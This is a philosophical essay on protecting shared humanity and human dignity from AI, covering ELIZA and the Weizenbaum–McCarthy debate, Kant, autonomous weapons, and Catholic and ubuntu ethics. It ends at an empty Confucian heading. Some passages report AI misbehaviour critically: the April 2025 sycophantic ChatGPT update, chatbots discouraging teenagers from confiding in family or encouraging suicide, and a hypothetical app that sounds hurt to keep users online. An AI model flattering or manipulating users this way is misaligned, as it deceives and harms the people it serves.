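# Protecting Shared Humanity and Foundational Human Values from AI

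## What shared humanity means and why AI puts it in question

Shared humanity is whatever human beings have in common that gives each of them a claim on the others, and their recognition of it in one another. A stranger who collapses in the street has a claim on the people walking past, even though they have promised him nothing, and they acknowledge it by stopping to help. Philosophers and religious traditions disagree about what the common element is. Proposals include reason, a soul, the ability to suffer, relationships with others, and intrinsic dignity, which is the equal worth every person has simply by being human.

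AI does little to the common element, since people will remain mortal and depend on others through a long childhood whatever software they use. The recognition is more vulnerable, because people recognise one another through activities such as listening, judging, nursing and writing letters, and machines can now do a version of many of these. Carnegie Council's *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 3* (2022), an essay by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, makes a similar division between human nature and the human condition, which also includes the events people face and what they do with their innate characteristics. Kaspersen and Wallach worry about the human condition, because people who hear often enough that machines make better decisions lose confidence in their own and hand over responsibility along with the decision.

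Arguments about protecting shared humanity tend to conflate three questions. They are which values need protection, how to recognise a practice that violates or erodes them, and what justification people of different cultures and faiths could accept. Answering one does not settle the others. Two sisters may agree that honesty matters but disagree about whether a eulogy drafted by a chatbot is dishonest. A bishop and a secular lawyer may agree that no machine should send a person to prison but find each other's reasons unconvincing.

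The usual claim is that some values are foundational, meaning that other values or institutions depend on them, so gains elsewhere cannot make up for their loss. Truthfulness is a plausible example. Contracts, witness testimony, consent to surgery and most friendships depend on the assumption that people usually mean what they say, and a society that lost this assumption could not make up for the damage with cheaper goods. The standard is demanding, because anyone who calls a value foundational has to explain what would fail without it. Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026), a statement by an American advocacy group, proposes five "pillars": relationships, cognitive capacities, inner worlds, identities, and work. It is easy to argue that cognitive capacities are foundational, because people use them to form their judgments and values.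 The argument is harder to make for work. The group argues that work gives people purpose and a way to take part in the world, but retired people often find both elsewhere, which suggests that other things can replace at least some of what a job provides.

Universalism is the view that some values hold for everyone, and relativism is the view that values hold only relative to a culture or outlook. Neither follows directly from a survey of what people believe. If every society approved of slavery, a universalist would say that every society was mistaken. A relativist can use the standards of pensioners' own culture to condemn a chatbot that cheats them, but cannot say that a culture that accepts the fraud is mistaken. The dispute matters in practice for AI because a company that releases one assistant in a hundred countries also releases one set of defaults about flattery, privacy and what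 children owe their parents.

### Violation and erosion

A violation wrongs an identifiable person through a particular act or system. Suppose a fraudster uses a program to call a woman in her grandson's voice and beg for bail money, and she pays. She is the victim, the call is the act, and a court knows roughly what to do: find the fraudster, recover the money, and perhaps ask what the company that sold the program did to prevent this.

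Erosion is a gradual weakening of a value, or of people's capacity to live by it, and it can happen without any single act causing it. For example, a widow might receive thirty kind letters of condolence, most of them drafted by a language model. It would be hard to say that any one of her friends has wronged her, since they meant the sympathy and some of them probably wrote better with the help. But if the habit spreads until everyone assumes it, she can no longer take a letter as a sign that a friend spent half an hour thinking about her husband. The few friends who still write their own letters lose something too, because theirs look like all the rest. And people who have never had to find words for another person's grief may be worse at finding them in person.

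People have long sent sympathy cards with ready-made verses, and they still mourn. Not every change of custom is an erosion, and the condolence example does not provide a test for telling the two apart. It does show that a loss can occur without a wrongdoer. The widow has no one to sue, so remedies such as lawsuits and fines, which need a plaintiff and a defendant, do not fit her case.

Violations can also cause erosion. After enough voice fraud, grandmothers stop trusting phone calls, and a grandson who really is in trouble cannot get help. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the same distrust lets a person caught on a genuine recording plausibly deny it once anyone's face or voice can be copied.

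### Wiener, Weizenbaum and the automated therapist

This worry predates AI. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against any use of a person that demands less of him, and credits him with less, than his full standing as a human being. His examples were the galley slave and the factory hand whose job uses a tiny fraction of his brain. Automation could free the factory hand, but Wiener did not expect it to do so by itself. He regarded the automatic machine as the economic equivalent of a slave, and wrote that workers who compete with slaves "must accept the economic conditions of slave labor." He also did not trust industrialists to restrain themselves, because in his experience they treated each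 new technical power as none of the government's business.

Wiener's other warning was about responsibility. He compared a machine that learns to the djinnee in the fairy tale, which is better left in its bottle. Such a machine, he argued, will not necessarily make the decisions its owners would have made, or even ones they could accept, and people who pass their responsibility to it will find that responsibility coming back to them. He also thought that an organisation could do much the same damage without computers, by using people as cogs.

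Wiener wrote mostly about machines that did not yet exist, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built one in the mid-1960s. His program, ELIZA, held typed conversations in English. As Weizenbaum explained in his 1966 paper, it scanned the typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. A user who typed that she was unhappy because of her mother might get back a request to say more about her family. If the program found no keyword, it replied with a general remark such as "please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who reflects the patient's words back to her. This role suited the program because such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform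 for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types to them, and that he never set out to make a chatbot.

People misinterpreted ELIZA more than Weizenbaum wanted. His secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Others announced that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that he had repeatedly denied this in print. A proposal from psychiatry disturbed him most. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues had written a similar program, and in 1966 they proposed that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Therapists would still help to design and run the system, and could reach far more people than they could one at a time. This was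 a humane proposal, since hospitals were short of staff. Weizenbaum answers it throughout his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

He wrote that he could see no way "to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might attain, but he argued that its intelligence, however great, must remain alien to some human affairs. He reasoned that people learn some things only because other people have treated them as human, while a computer acquires its knowledge in some other way. A child, for example, learns what comfort is by being comforted.

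Weizenbaum also distinguished between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's short guide to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, and choosing as the result of judgment, which can take in emotions and other things that can't be reduced to numbers. For example, a program decides when it weighs income against debt and refuses a loan, but a woman wondering whether to lend her brother money, knowing what a refusal would do to him, has to choose. Weizenbaum concluded that people should not substitute a computer for any human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people. He rejected automated psychotherapy as immoral, and said explicitly that his objection was not that it was technically infeasible.

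The case so far relies heavily on the claim that machines are alien. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) raised an objection to computer therapy that does not depend on what the machine understands and applies even if the patient gets better. He wrote that surgeons must see a patient partly as an object in order to cut, and that many come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He thought it worse for patients to learn to see themselves as objects. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image", and that the resulting picture of what it means to be human would do the culture more harm than it could bear. He compared such a cure to prefrontal lobotomy, which also relieved certain disorders but did harm in the process. The harm he describes is gradual, and any one patient might still leave the session feeling well.

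John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, thought this was moralising. Reviewing the book in January 1977 for *Physics Today*, the magazine of AIP, the American Institute of Physics, he complained that Weizenbaum condemned experiments as "obscene" without showing that they were dangerous or would fail. McCarthy granted that success in modelling the mind would raise questions of policy, and that the public was entitled to decide them. But he found it absurd to ask presidential candidates to debate computer psychiatry while no program could practise it, and when the time came he wanted people to weigh costs and benefits. (A reader wrote in to complain that AIP had given the book to a man whose own work Weizenbaum attacks in it. That is a fair complaint about the editors, and it leaves McCarthy's argument where it was.)

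In an earlier reply, *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) called work on a computer therapist premature and said there was no candidate he would support. He then asked whether it was immoral even to try, assuming medicine's customary precautions for testing efficacy and side effects. He wanted a definition of obscenity that would let a graduate student know in advance whether he was guilty of it. He also disputed the claim that a computer's different experience must leave it unable to understand people, pointing to people who are deaf and blind but still form a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

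That last example is weaker than it looks, because deaf-blind people have been raised, taught and comforted by other human beings, which is the experience Weizenbaum thought a machine must lack. McCarthy's request for a test is stronger. Weizenbaum called his view of machine therapy a belief and a fear, and he offered no way for someone who did not share it to check it. But the medical trial McCarthy had in mind would not settle the matter either, because it compares symptoms and side effects only in the patients who enrol. If machine therapy damages how a whole society thinks about persons, patients outside the trial are harmed too, and the treatment could get excellent results while the damage continued. The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests, including that psychotherapy is sometimes worth having. They disagreed about how anyone could recognise the threat and what would justify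 stopping it.

### What has changed since ELIZA

Companies now offer programs as confidants and therapists, so the debate that McCarthy thought premature is due. These programs still use Weizenbaum's chatbot format, although engineers produce the replies in an entirely different way. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on his ideas, notes that OpenAI chose this format when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and suggests that the ability to create personas was probably the attraction.

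Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand. A modern assistant begins as a language model, which engineers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. They then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the standard method. About forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts at the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is set to 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time when it scores one point higher. Finally, the researchers adjusted the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started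 with.

Paid raters can be instructed to reward candour, but ordinary users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for any reason. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on those buttons to an update of ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so freely that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that the update's changes had together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, meaning an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. ELIZA's users read sympathy into its stock phrases, whereas a present-day assistant's sympathy is partly a product of what earlier users liked. A rating also records how an answer felt at the time, but not what the user did afterwards, such as whether she rang her sister.

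The scale has changed as well. ELIZA ran on a time-shared computer at MIT, for people with access to one of its typewriter terminals. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. The best published breakdown of what they talk about is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which classified a large sample of consumer conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share comes to some 340 million a week. Another 8% or so asked for help with personal writing or communication, which would include a letter of condolence. These figures leave out apps that sell companionship as their main product, so they understate how much people use AI for personal matters.

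The Center for Humane Technology blames the business model. It argues that companies that profit from engagement market AI "friends" and "therapists" that never judge and are always available, and that people who grow used to constant agreement begin to find the ordinary friction of human company annoying. The mechanism is plausible, and it fits what happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. But the gravest cases in the group's statement, in which chatbots discouraged vulnerable teenagers from confiding in their families or encouraged suicide, are violations with identifiable victims. The group offers no measurements of the slower change in what people expect of one another.

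## Human dignity as the limit on what AI may do

In 1785 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed roughly the kind of test that McCarthy later asked Weizenbaum for. He wrote that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers call this the formula of humanity. Kant also held that a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, whereas a person has dignity and cannot be replaced. If he was right, dignity easily meets the standard for a foundational value.

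Kant thought people have dignity because they can reason and set moral rules for themselves. Christians had long held that people have dignity because God made them in his own image. Both accounts describe intrinsic dignity, which nobody can earn or forfeit. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, distinguish it from status dignity, which comes in degrees and depends on rank, manners or virtue. For example, a judge who comes to court drunk loses much of his status dignity but keeps his intrinsic dignity.

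### Using people and merely using them

The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing anything wrong. A diner uses a waiter to get dinner, and the waiter uses the diner to earn a tip. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. Kant argued that the lender cannot possibly agree to such treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* sets out several readings of that remark. The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes it to mean that one person uses another merely as a means when the other has no chance to stop it by refusing. The lender cannot refuse the fraud because he does not know about it. A woman being mugged knows what is happening, but the mugger will take her purse even if she refuses.

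This reading needs revising, because an act can be permissible even when the person it affects has no chance to refuse. A passer-by does no wrong by resuscitating a jogger who has collapsed. A man may lie to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party secret, but the sister-in-law presumably wants the party to be a surprise too. Deception and coercion look worst when they serve a purpose the victim does not share. Philosophers also disagree about whether the ban is absolute, as Kant thought. Others treat it as a very strong reason that stronger reasons can occasionally outweigh, and they would use one person without asking him if that saved a million from a nuclear attack.

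Opponents of slavery appealed to Kant's formula, as the philosopher Kleingeld notes, but dignity became a common legal term only after the Second World War. Green (2025) notes in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* that the founders of the League of Nations aimed in 1919 at peace and security but not at dignity or rights. The drafters of the UN Charter, by contrast, put the dignity and worth of the human person in its preamble, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 mentions dignity in its first line. West Germany's 1949 constitution began by declaring human dignity inviolable. The two human rights covenants of 1966 present the rights they guarantee as based on dignity, as Perišić (2025) points out in *Killed by Robot or Human*, and most national constitutions now mention dignity.

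The word had a job to do in these documents. A government that regards rights as a reward for loyalty or usefulness can withdraw them. A government that acknowledges a worth it did not confer has no such power, and the people who gain most from this are the ones nobody finds useful. The same reasoning gives the strongest case for making dignity the limit on what AI may do. If people's claims on one another depended on how well they calculate, write or console, every improvement in AI would weaken those claims. Intrinsic dignity does not depend on performance, so a better machine takes nothing away from it. (If a machine ever came to have dignity as well, that would not reduce anyone else's.)

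### What the formula forbids in AI

The formula applies most directly to manipulation. Suppose the designers of a companion app discover that users who type goodbye will stay another ten minutes if the character sounds hurt, so they program it to sound hurt. The company is using its customer's kindness to sell advertising. She cannot agree to this, because the trick works only while she does not recognize it. If she had asked an app to nag her about cigarettes, the nagging could be just as relentless, but she would know about it and share its purpose. The formula therefore condemns influence that would stop working if she knew what the company was doing and why, but not every appeal to emotion. It applies less strongly to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which nobody at OpenAI appears to have planned as a trick. It would apply more strongly to a company that found out about such flattery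 and left it in place because it kept people online.

The case against scoring people's worth starts from equality. If everyone has the same dignity and it has no degrees, any score that ranks people by how much they matter is false, whatever data it uses. Most scores do not rank people's worth. A bank that estimates whether a borrower will repay is predicting one thing about him, and a hospital that gives its last ventilator to the patient most likely to recover is comparing how much the ventilator would help each patient. But if the hospital used a program that ranked patients by their value to society, it would be treating some of them as worth less than others. Kant's formula applies here even though the hospital would not be using the low-ranked patients for anything, because the formula also requires treating people as ends, and Kant held that contempt alone can violate that requirement.

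Human dignity plausibly rules out grave decisions that no person answers for. Suppose a program refuses a family asylum, and the officials who run it can tell the family only that their score was too low. Treating people as ends plausibly includes owing them reasons for doing them serious harm. Those reasons must belong to someone who could have decided otherwise and whom the family can challenge. A program can print an explanation but cannot owe one, so unless an official adopts the result as his own judgment, nobody owes the family an answer for the harm.

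This derivation is less secure than the one about manipulation, because the family might sensibly prefer an accurate program to a tired official who can give reasons. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, addressed this difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life* (2017). He imagined computers whose rulings lawyers could not tell from those of human judges, and thought people would still refuse to accept justice from them. He may be right about how people would react, but it is harder to show that the reaction is justified. He tried to show this for the decision to kill someone.

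### A weapon that chooses whom to kill

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that independently selects and attacks targets. Many objections to such weapons concern error, such as a machine mistaking a farmer with a hunting rifle for a fighter. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) warned campaigners against leading with this objection, because engineers might answer it with better sensors and because it suggests that killing soldiers this way is acceptable if civilians are unharmed. Human Rights Watch also objects on grounds of dignity, arguing that a machine would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life.

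Heyns separated the question of whether machines can target people lawfully from the question of whether they should. On the first, he conceded that robots might save many civilians over many encounters. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. But he argued that even if robots killed only people whom the law of war allows soldiers to kill, using robots to kill them would still wrong them.

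Heyns argued that an enemy fighter loses the law's protection against attack but keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. Dignity entitles him to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable person, so before he is killed, someone must consider whether force is really necessary in his case. The people who program and launch an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in the abstract, without knowing whom it will kill. The machine cannot make the judgment they left out, so the man is treated as an object in the way. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as a violation of the right to life, and they object even when every prisoner is guilty.

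The comparison shows that the argument is about more than error. It also shows that "merely as a means" is the wrong objection, since an army that kills an enemy does not normally use him for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony rail. The usher treats the spectator as an obstacle but does not use her. The objection to the weapon must be that nobody treated the man it killed as an end.

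Part of Heyns's case depends on mercy. A soldier may decline to kill someone he could lawfully kill, as the German pilot Franz Stigler did in December 1943 when he escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety. A machine will fire whenever its instructions permit. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI makes the related legal point that autonomous weapons turn a permission to use force into something close to an order. But if the worry is that fewer people will be spared, it is a worry about numbers, which engineers could address by programming the weapon to hold its fire more often. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance to plead with anyone. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) rejects arguments like this one, reading them as claims to moral rights that the law of war has never given combatants.

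Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, is the most determined opponent of the case against autonomous weapons. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that the critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do, which may happen soon at sea but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. He thinks the law mostly depends on things a machine could learn to recognise, such as a uniform or raised hands. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that anyone who rejects these weapons on principle must reject them even if they would kill fewer civilians.

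In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic reply that no serious critic believes soldiers are good. They argue that killing has a moral meaning only for human beings, who can grasp what it is to end a life, and that giving the task to a machine removes the only party able to bear its moral weight. This is a real difference between a soldier and a weapon, but it does not answer Heller's point about civilians, who have dignity too. A Kantian can usually say that we may not wrong one person to save five others, but here the army will kill some people by mistake whichever weapon it chooses. If human gunners would kill a hundred more bystanders than the machine, the army would need to explain to their families why it chose the gunners, and the dignity of enemy fighters seems a poor reason. I would not expect an absolute ban to survive a gap that large, though no one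 has shown that the gap exists.

Another difficulty with the dignity argument is that older weapons seem just as bad. In an essay for Lawfare, Saxton asked whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with more dignity than the victims of an autonomous gun would. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, observes that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that is shared by all autonomous weapons, is unique to them, and always offends dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but concludes that other weapons offend dignity too, and that campaigners should not rely on this argument alone.

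Heyns's argument applies to any weapon that kills without anyone's judgment about the killing, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Landmines kill this way, and in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns listed the same concern among the reasons states banned them. Some weapons with human operators come close. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems whose operators may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. But Heyns required deliberation only somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, not before every shot. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack a particular column of tanks within the next hour has arguably met this requirement. The argument therefore rules out some weapons that have a person at the controls and permits some that don't, which makes it awkward to campaign on but is not a flaw in the reasoning.

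An army also cannot meet the objection by naming someone to take the blame. The 2013 report warned of a "responsibility vacuum", since programmers, manufacturers and commanders could each plausibly deny liability, and it mentioned assigning responsibility in advance as one remedy. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) makes the same suggestion and grants that it may be unfair to the person assigned responsibility. The dead man's family would then have someone to sue, but still nobody would have considered whether he needed to die.

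### Whether the word does any work

Doubts about the concept of dignity are older than the dispute over AI. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that doctors could drop the word because it adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. Five years later the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked a report on dignity and bioethics, calling the concept "squishy" and subjective. Rueda and his twelve co-authors apply these criticisms to AI. They note that the EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it, and that a UN report on AI invokes it for concerns ranging from nudging to criminal sentencing.

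Rueda and colleagues begin by asking how AI could threaten intrinsic dignity if it is inviolable and nothing can damage it. Status dignity can be damaged, but a critic who appeals to it has to specify the harm. They suggest that people who speak of a violation probably mean that someone was treated as if he had no dignity. This is a good answer, and less of a concession than they make it sound. The victim of a burglary still owns the stolen television, but the burglar has violated her property rights. Similarly, the German constitution calls dignity inviolable in the sense that no one may violate it, so it can without contradiction also require the state to respect and protect it.

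Rueda and colleagues also object that people invoke dignity on both sides of the same dispute. Some writers defend care robots for the elderly in the name of dignity, and others oppose them on the same grounds. Sex robots might honour the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives while offending the dignity of women. Rueda and colleagues admit that other ethical principles probably have the same problem. Asking whether anyone is treating a person as if she did not count settles some of these cases, but the answer depends on how people use the robot. A lifting machine that lets an old woman reach the toilet without waiting for a nurse passes this test, but the same machine fails if the home bought it so that no one would have to visit her. The test is less useful for sex robots, where the alleged insult is to women in general and it is hard to say who has been treated as worthless.

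Their most serious objection is that dignity often stands in for something more definite, such as autonomy, equality or the avoidance of harm, and that debate would go better if people named what they meant. They add that the word stirs strong feelings and can work as a slogan that ends a discussion. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, agree that it can work as a slogan, but think writers can solve this by stating which kind of dignity they mean and whether they are concerned with what designers do or how users feel. Researchers can measure the feeling with questionnaires, which they have tested in the West and in the global South.

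Lamberton and colleagues also deny that autonomy or equality can replace dignity, which they compare to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation all contribute to a person's status, but income alone is not enough to determine it, because a plumber may be rich and a lecturer poor. Similarly, they argue, a designer who considers only autonomy will miss unfairness, and one who considers only equality may build something uniform that restricts freedom. This argument is stronger against equating dignity with autonomy than against equating it with all the values that contribute to it, because a researcher who already knows a family's income, education and occupations may have little more to learn from a separate measure of status.

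Dignity can explain wrongs that suffering and loss of autonomy cannot. Suppose the staff of a nursing home use an AI video tool to make a man with advanced dementia appear to sing rude songs, and they laugh at it among themselves. He feels no pain, never finds out, and has little autonomy left to infringe. They have still wronged him, and the natural explanation is that they treated him as a toy when he is owed the same respect as anyone else. A critic who calls this a failure of equality must mean equality of worth, since the man is not the staff's equal in strength, understanding or independence, and equal worth is what intrinsic dignity means. The case is harder for Kant than for the Christian tradition, because Kant tied dignity to reason, and scholars still dispute whether he would extend it to people who have lost their reason.

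The questionnaires measure how respected users feel, which is different from dignity as a worth that has no price. A flattering chatbot might score very well while the company exploits its users, and the questionnaires would miss the victims of a weapon because nobody surveys them. Lamberton and colleagues advise examining designers' conduct separately, which would catch some of these problems. But they also accept that dignity may rank below scientific discovery or efficiency in some settings. That is sensible if dignity means how respected a customer feels when she uses a product. Dignity as a worth without price cannot be ranked this way, so it can't serve as a limit on what AI may do if it gives way to efficiency.

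Green defends the word on practical grounds, arguing that dignity serves in human rights law as a political tool for preventing atrocities and that its critics should test a replacement before they discard it. The record since 1945 gives him some support, but a word that helps rally governments against massacre can still be too vague to settle whether a hospital may use a particular program. For that purpose, Rueda and colleagues are largely right that people should say what they mean. In the companion app case, saying that the company deceived its customer is more informative than saying that it offended her dignity. Dignity explains why her consent mattered and why the company cannot excuse the deception by pointing to its profits or to the pleasure of its other users.

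It explains much less about erosion. To show that someone's dignity has been violated, a critic has to identify people who acted as if that person did not matter, whether they wrote the program, bought it or relied on its results. The widow with the machine-drafted letters cannot point to anyone who did, since her friends wrote because she mattered to them. If she has lost something, the loss is in the exchange between her and her friends.

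## Humanity as relationship: Catholic, African and Confucian views

Several traditions hold that the relationships between people most need protection. These relationships consist of the care people give, the recognition they show by giving it, and the dependence on one another that makes both necessary. Most of these traditions keep the idea of dignity but disagree with Kant about where it comes from.

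One case helps to compare these views. A retired bus driver of eighty-four, a widower, lives alone. His daughter lives two hours away and visits every other Sunday. She buys him a companion robot that chats about football, remembers his old routes and reminds him to take his pills. He knows it is a machine, and he likes it. Nobody has tricked or forced him, so Kant's formula gives little reason to object.

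### Leo XIV on human limits

Leo XIV, the first US-born pope, chose his name mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with the encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV thought AI required a similar response. He signed his own encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later, according to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*.

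*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and they wanted to make a name for themselves. Leo thinks they chose uniformity over communion, and ended up unable to understand one another. Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, gave each family a section to repair and listened to their concerns. Leo credits technology with greatly improving living conditions and does not regard it as an enemy of humanity. But he objects that private companies, often transnational, now drive its development with more resources than many governments have.

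This helps explain his demand that AI be "disarmed". He discusses AI weapons in the letter's final chapter, but the demand seems to cover any use of AI to dominate other people. For example, the company whose app sounds hurt when users say goodbye has power over them even if it never threatens them.

Leo's central argument is that if people are valued for their efficiency, they will count for less once they are ill, disabled or old, and everyone will come to see those conditions as defects for technology to remove. Leo thinks this misunderstands human limits. Illness and age can open people to one another, because someone who can't manage alone has to trust somebody, and whoever helps has to notice what he needs. For example, a student may know his neighbour only because the neighbour can no longer carry his own shopping upstairs. Leo concludes that humanity must not be "replaced or surpassed".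 Transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings through technology, reject that conclusion.

The observation about illness and age is only sometimes true. Illness also drives people apart, as when friends stop calling because they don't know what to say. Many old people who need help get none. A limit gives other people an opportunity to come closer, but they may not take it.

Readers who do not share Leo's faith can accept much of this. They can check from experience whether need brings people together, and they may have their own reasons for thinking efficiency a poor measure of worth. Other steps in his argument depend on religious belief. Leo bases equal dignity on the image of God in each person and holds that the mystery of humanity becomes clear only in Christ. He also thinks people can authentically become more than human through grace, God's freely given help. Without these beliefs,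 his warning against surpassing humanity loses much of its support. The value of mutual care does not show that people must stay as they are, since a woman who lived to two hundred might still need her neighbours.

Two Vatican departments had already laid much of the groundwork in *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI and human intelligence. They warned that treating AI as equivalent to human intelligence encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. They described human intelligence as bodily and relational, and AI as one of its products. They also wrote that nobody should pass off an AI as a person, and that replacing carers with machines could worsen the loneliness that often comes with illness. Leo adopts this account of the person and builds an argument about limits and power on it.

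### Ubuntu

Ubuntu means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa. People usually explain it with the saying "a person is a person through other persons". Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, explains that the saying is mainly a claim about how to live, though in English it sounds like a reminder that nobody survives alone. In this usage, someone can be more or less of a person, and the goal of life is to become a fuller one through relationships with others. Archbishop Desmond Tutu remarked that saying someone has ubuntu is high praise.

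Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who moved to South Africa in 1999, has turned this idea into a theory of right and wrong. He divides communal relationships into two parts, identity and solidarity. Identity means thinking of oneself and others as "we" and working together on shared projects. Solidarity means helping others for their own sake, usually out of sympathy. Workers and managers in a firm may have identity without solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows only solidarity. Together, the two are roughly what English speakers call friendliness.

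Metz (2014) holds that people have dignity because they are capable of communal relationships, both as givers and as receivers, and that an act is wrong if it degrades that capacity. The ability to relate to others takes the place that Kant gave to reason. Metz does not conclude that people should produce as much friendliness as they can, because that would permit seriously harming an innocent person whenever the harm brought everyone else closer together. On his account, torture and slavery are wrong because they are extremely unfriendly treatment of beings whose capacity for friendliness makes them special. The same principle supports rights to food, schooling and health care, which people need to use this capacity.

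In the preface to *A Relational Moral Theory* (Metz, 2022), Metz describes himself as an outsider who still does not know an indigenous African language well. He does not claim to report what any African people believes. Many sub-Saharan peoples believe that the dead continue to guide their clans, but Metz gives ancestors no essential role because he wants a theory that philosophers elsewhere could accept. The philosopher Edwin Etieyibo calls this selective approach cultural imperialism. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) replies that every long tradition has insights and gaps, and that he sees no reason to preserve the sexism in this one. That is a fair defence of the theory, but because Metz is selective, agreement with him is weak evidence of agreement with the people whose ideas he used.

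Metz treats robots as tools and holds their makers responsible for what the robots do. In his chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology*, edited by Okyere-Manu (2021), he asks how to program them and argues against simply maximising everyone's well-being. He would have a household robot welcome visitors but, by default, save the owner's mother first in an emergency, even if the visitor were younger and healthier. He also argues that a doctor should not let a nursing robot neglect a long-standing patient whenever another doctor's patient needs it slightly more. Many people would agree about the mother, but the hospital example is less convincing because a new patient with no history on the ward would always come second, which hospitals have good reason to prevent.

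Sabelo Mhlambi applies ubuntu to the companies and institutions that use AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises his thesis that the harms of automated decision-making are essentially violations of relational personhood. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that Mhlambi blames a Western tradition that made rationality the mark of a person. If reasoning makes someone a person, it seems natural to study people one at a time as sources of data. Predictive policing does this when it separates a man's data from the community that would make sense of his behaviour. Mhlambi thinks this weakens both the man and the community.

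In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi says that building AI through fairness and consensus will always be slow, and "that's fine". Metz sees the African practice of seeking everyone's agreement as a way of respecting individuals, and Leo admires Nehemiah for consulting the families. All three worry that a system may serve people well even though nobody asked them about it.

Ubuntu can also become a label for conclusions that people have reached in other ways. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) examines whether Ubuntu changes the analysis and finds that it does in one area, consent to data use. The usual model lets each person decide about her own data, but data about one person often affects others. The robot on the kitchen table records the daughter's worries about her marriage and the neighbour's remarks about his landlord, and the bus driver cannot consent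 for them. The article acknowledges that other relational theories can support the same point.

### Roles and practice in Confucian ethics

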